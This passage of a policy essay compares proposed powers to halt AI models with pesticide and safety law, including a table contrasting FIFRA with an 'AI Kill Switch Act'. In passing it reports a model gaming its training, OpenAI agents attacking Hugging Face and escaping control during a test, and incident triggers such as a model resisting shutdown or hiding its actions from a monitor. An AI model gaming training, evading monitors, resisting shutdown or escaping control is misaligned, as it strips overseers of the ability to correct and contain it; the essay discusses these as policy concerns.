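Some people would rather leave the decision to halt to a judge, as California's SB 1047 would have done. Workplace safety law works this way. According to Perez, a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger can only warn the employer and workers, and recommend that the Secretary of Labor go to court.

This is the best protection against misuse, because officials have to convince someone outside their department before anything stops. If Anthropic's account of the evidence is right, the Commerce Department might well have failed to do so. The usual objection is delay. Judges can grant emergency orders quickly, and have done so against networks of hijacked computers, but Perez thinks courts are least able to help when a catastrophe unfolds faster than they can act.

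The Clean Air Act normally requires the regulator to sue, but lets it issue its own order for up to sixty days if a lawsuit is not practicable. This is a sensible compromise. Applied to AI, it would keep the emergency power but normally require a judge's approval.

Others prefer to make developers pay for the harm they cause. In comments that LawAI (2025) published, Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold argued that properly designed liability is compatible with innovation and well suited to uncertainty. They also warned against safe harbours, which would limit the liability of developers that met certain conditions. Liability has an advantage over regulation because a developer that expects to pay has a reason to act on dangers that only it knows about. Dow may have given up 2,4,5-T partly because of lawsuits over Agent Orange.

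But compensation comes after the harm, and a company cannot pay more than it and its insurers have. Liability is therefore weakest at deterring the largest disasters, which are the main reason for wanting an emergency power. Liability and an emergency power can coexist, and Arnold has since called for defined government powers to respond to incidents as well.

Voluntary pauses can be the fastest because the developer already has the evidence and the controls. They have support inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,293 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to pace automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed agreed checkpoints and independent evaluators inside the companies who would have the right to publish. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day.

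Companies do sometimes pause. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had delayed its own work twice earlier in the year, once after finding that a model was gaming its training. But outsiders could not have relied on those pauses, because the company had not announced them. AMVAC's promise to stop selling DCPA was similarly unreliable because EPA could neither check nor enforce it. O'Brien and colleagues add that a company that withdraws a model early may lose ground to less careful competitors. Perez objects that slowing development does not settle who can stop a deployed model when it goes wrong.

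### What counts as an emergency, and how long it lasts

If Congress does want a halt power, the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a useful comparison, because it answers many of the same questions as FIFRA:

| | FIFRA emergency suspension | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious harm is likely before a hearing could finish | A listed incident has already happened |
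| Expiry | After 90 days if no cancellation notice follows | None |
| Possible measures | Stop some or all uses | Block particular users or uses, cut off access or shut the model down |
| Users' losses | EPA must weigh them | Not mentioned for emergency orders |
| Who can challenge the order | Registrants, and users with a registrant's agreement | The company that received it |
| Court | District court, which can only stay the order | D.C. Circuit; remedies not stated |
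| Compensation | Farmers and other end users, for the product itself | None |

FIFRA's trigger would suit AI only with a much shorter hearing. Suppose a bypass is likely to cause serious harm over the next two months but not in the next ten days. If a hearing can take 148 days, the harm is likely to occur before it ends, so the regulator can treat the case as an emergency and hear the developer afterwards. The developer would be heard first if the statute limited the hearing to ten calendar days. A firm limit would also stop the regulator from expanding its emergency power by working slowly. A ten-day hearing would be less thorough, but the decision is preliminary and the developer may be able to fix the problem soon afterwards.

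The Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act only after an incident, not on a prediction. One such incident is unintended behaviour by a model that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. Others are a model interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitor or escaping its operator's control. This requirement is harder to abuse than a forecast, and it would probably not have allowed the June order, since nobody had reported such an incident. But it could also leave officials waiting for a disaster they had good reason to expect.

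The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. The OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the bill might not have covered the best-known recent case of agents escaping control. The bill's text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents left the controlled environment, but Congress could easily settle the point in advance.

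The ban on 2,4,5-T shows why an expiry date matters. EPA weighed the benefits that would be lost over three and a half months, but the ban lasted almost six years. Perez suggests that an AI order should lapse after a short period unless the regulator shows again that it is necessary. The order should also state what the company must do to resume and who decides whether it has done so.

If halt orders expire, a dangerous model could be released because an official missed a deadline. The order grounding the 737 MAX had no end date and lasted twenty months, until the regulator had approved the repairs. But a regulator that still has good evidence should be able to renew an order on time. Automatic renewal may be the greater risk. When a court blocked the 2010 drilling ban, the Department of the Interior withdrew it and issued another to the same effect. An AI statute could require new evidence,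 or a judge's approval, for any renewal.

### Halting part of a model's use

Officials often do not need to stop a whole model. O'Brien and colleagues describe several milder steps: blocking certain users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing a capability or forbidding a high-risk use. In one example, a company cuts the number of requests most customers can send but exempts emergency services. In a real case from car regulation, the federal safety regulator recalled two million Teslas over a driver-assistance feature, and the company changed the software remotely without taking any cars off the road.

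EPA worried that dinoseb sold for one crop would end up on another. A developer that hosts its model can enforce a restriction much better, because every request passes through its system. But if people can bypass the safeguard that blocks hacking requests, ordering the developer to block them achieves little until it has a better safeguard.

Partial halts also need preparation. Anthropic had to shut out all its users in June because it could not sort them by nationality. A statute could require developers, before they release a model, to build and test the controls that a partial halt would likely need.

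The same preparation would help officials weigh users' losses. In its hurried review of dinoseb, EPA never reached some of the growers who most needed the chemical. An AI regulator could ask developers in advance which hospitals, utilities and other essential services rely on a model and what they would use instead. If it considered only the average customer, it would repeat EPA's mistake of relying on national crop figures. The Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but not when issuing an emergency order.

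### Who can object, and what a judge can do

Under the Kill Switch Act, the company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and would normally get an answer five days later. The model would stay off in the meantime. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of its issue. The agency's review would be admirably quick, but customers could not challenge the order.

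Letting customers challenge a halt order could matter more for AI than it did for dinoseb, because a developer that depends on the government's goodwill may accept an order it thinks unlawful. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 even though it said such a process should not become the long-term default. But if each of a model's millions of users could sue, a regulator would spend the emergency in court. A fair compromise would let customers with a large, specific loss challenge the order in one combined case, whether or not the developer contests it. People at risk from the model could join the same case to defend the order, as farmworkers did over dinoseb.

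The choice of court is also questionable. Unlike FIFRA, the Kill Switch Act would send challenges straight to an appeals court, which would have little factual record to review after a few days of reconsideration. A district judge could hear witnesses, in private if the evidence was secret.

Judges also need an option between leaving a ban in place and lifting it entirely, which FIFRA does not give them. Judge Redden's twelve conditions for using dinoseb were a reasonable attempt at this, but the law did not allow them. In an AI case, a judge might want to restore a model for most purposes while keeping its hacking abilities disabled. Judges know little about designing such limits, so a statute could let them choose among measures that the regulator or developer had already tested, or give the regulator a few days to propose one.

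### Who pays

Under the old pesticide rules, the expected compensation bills far exceeded the pesticide programme's annual budget, which shows how compensation can backfire. An AI halt leaves no chemical stocks to destroy, but the lost sales could be large. The Kill Switch Act covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI. A company at that threshold would lose about $26 million in sales during a 19-day halt if all that revenue came from the halted model.

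If the regulator had to pay such sums from its own budget, it might hesitate to act when it should. If nobody paid, officials would have less reason to be careful, and developers would have more reason to hide bad test results. Congress could instead pay from general government funds when a court found an order unlawful. Some mistakes would still go uncompensated, because courts can uphold poorly supported orders, as Judge Harvey did with orders he thought rested on weak evidence.

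Customers need a separate rule. FIFRA pays farmers for banned pesticide but not for lost crops. The AI equivalent, a refund for the unused part of a subscription, would satisfy most people but do almost nothing for a business that had to stop work. Paying for all such losses would be very expensive and would reward businesses for having no backup. A better rule would probably refund the subscription and require essential services to keep an alternative ready.
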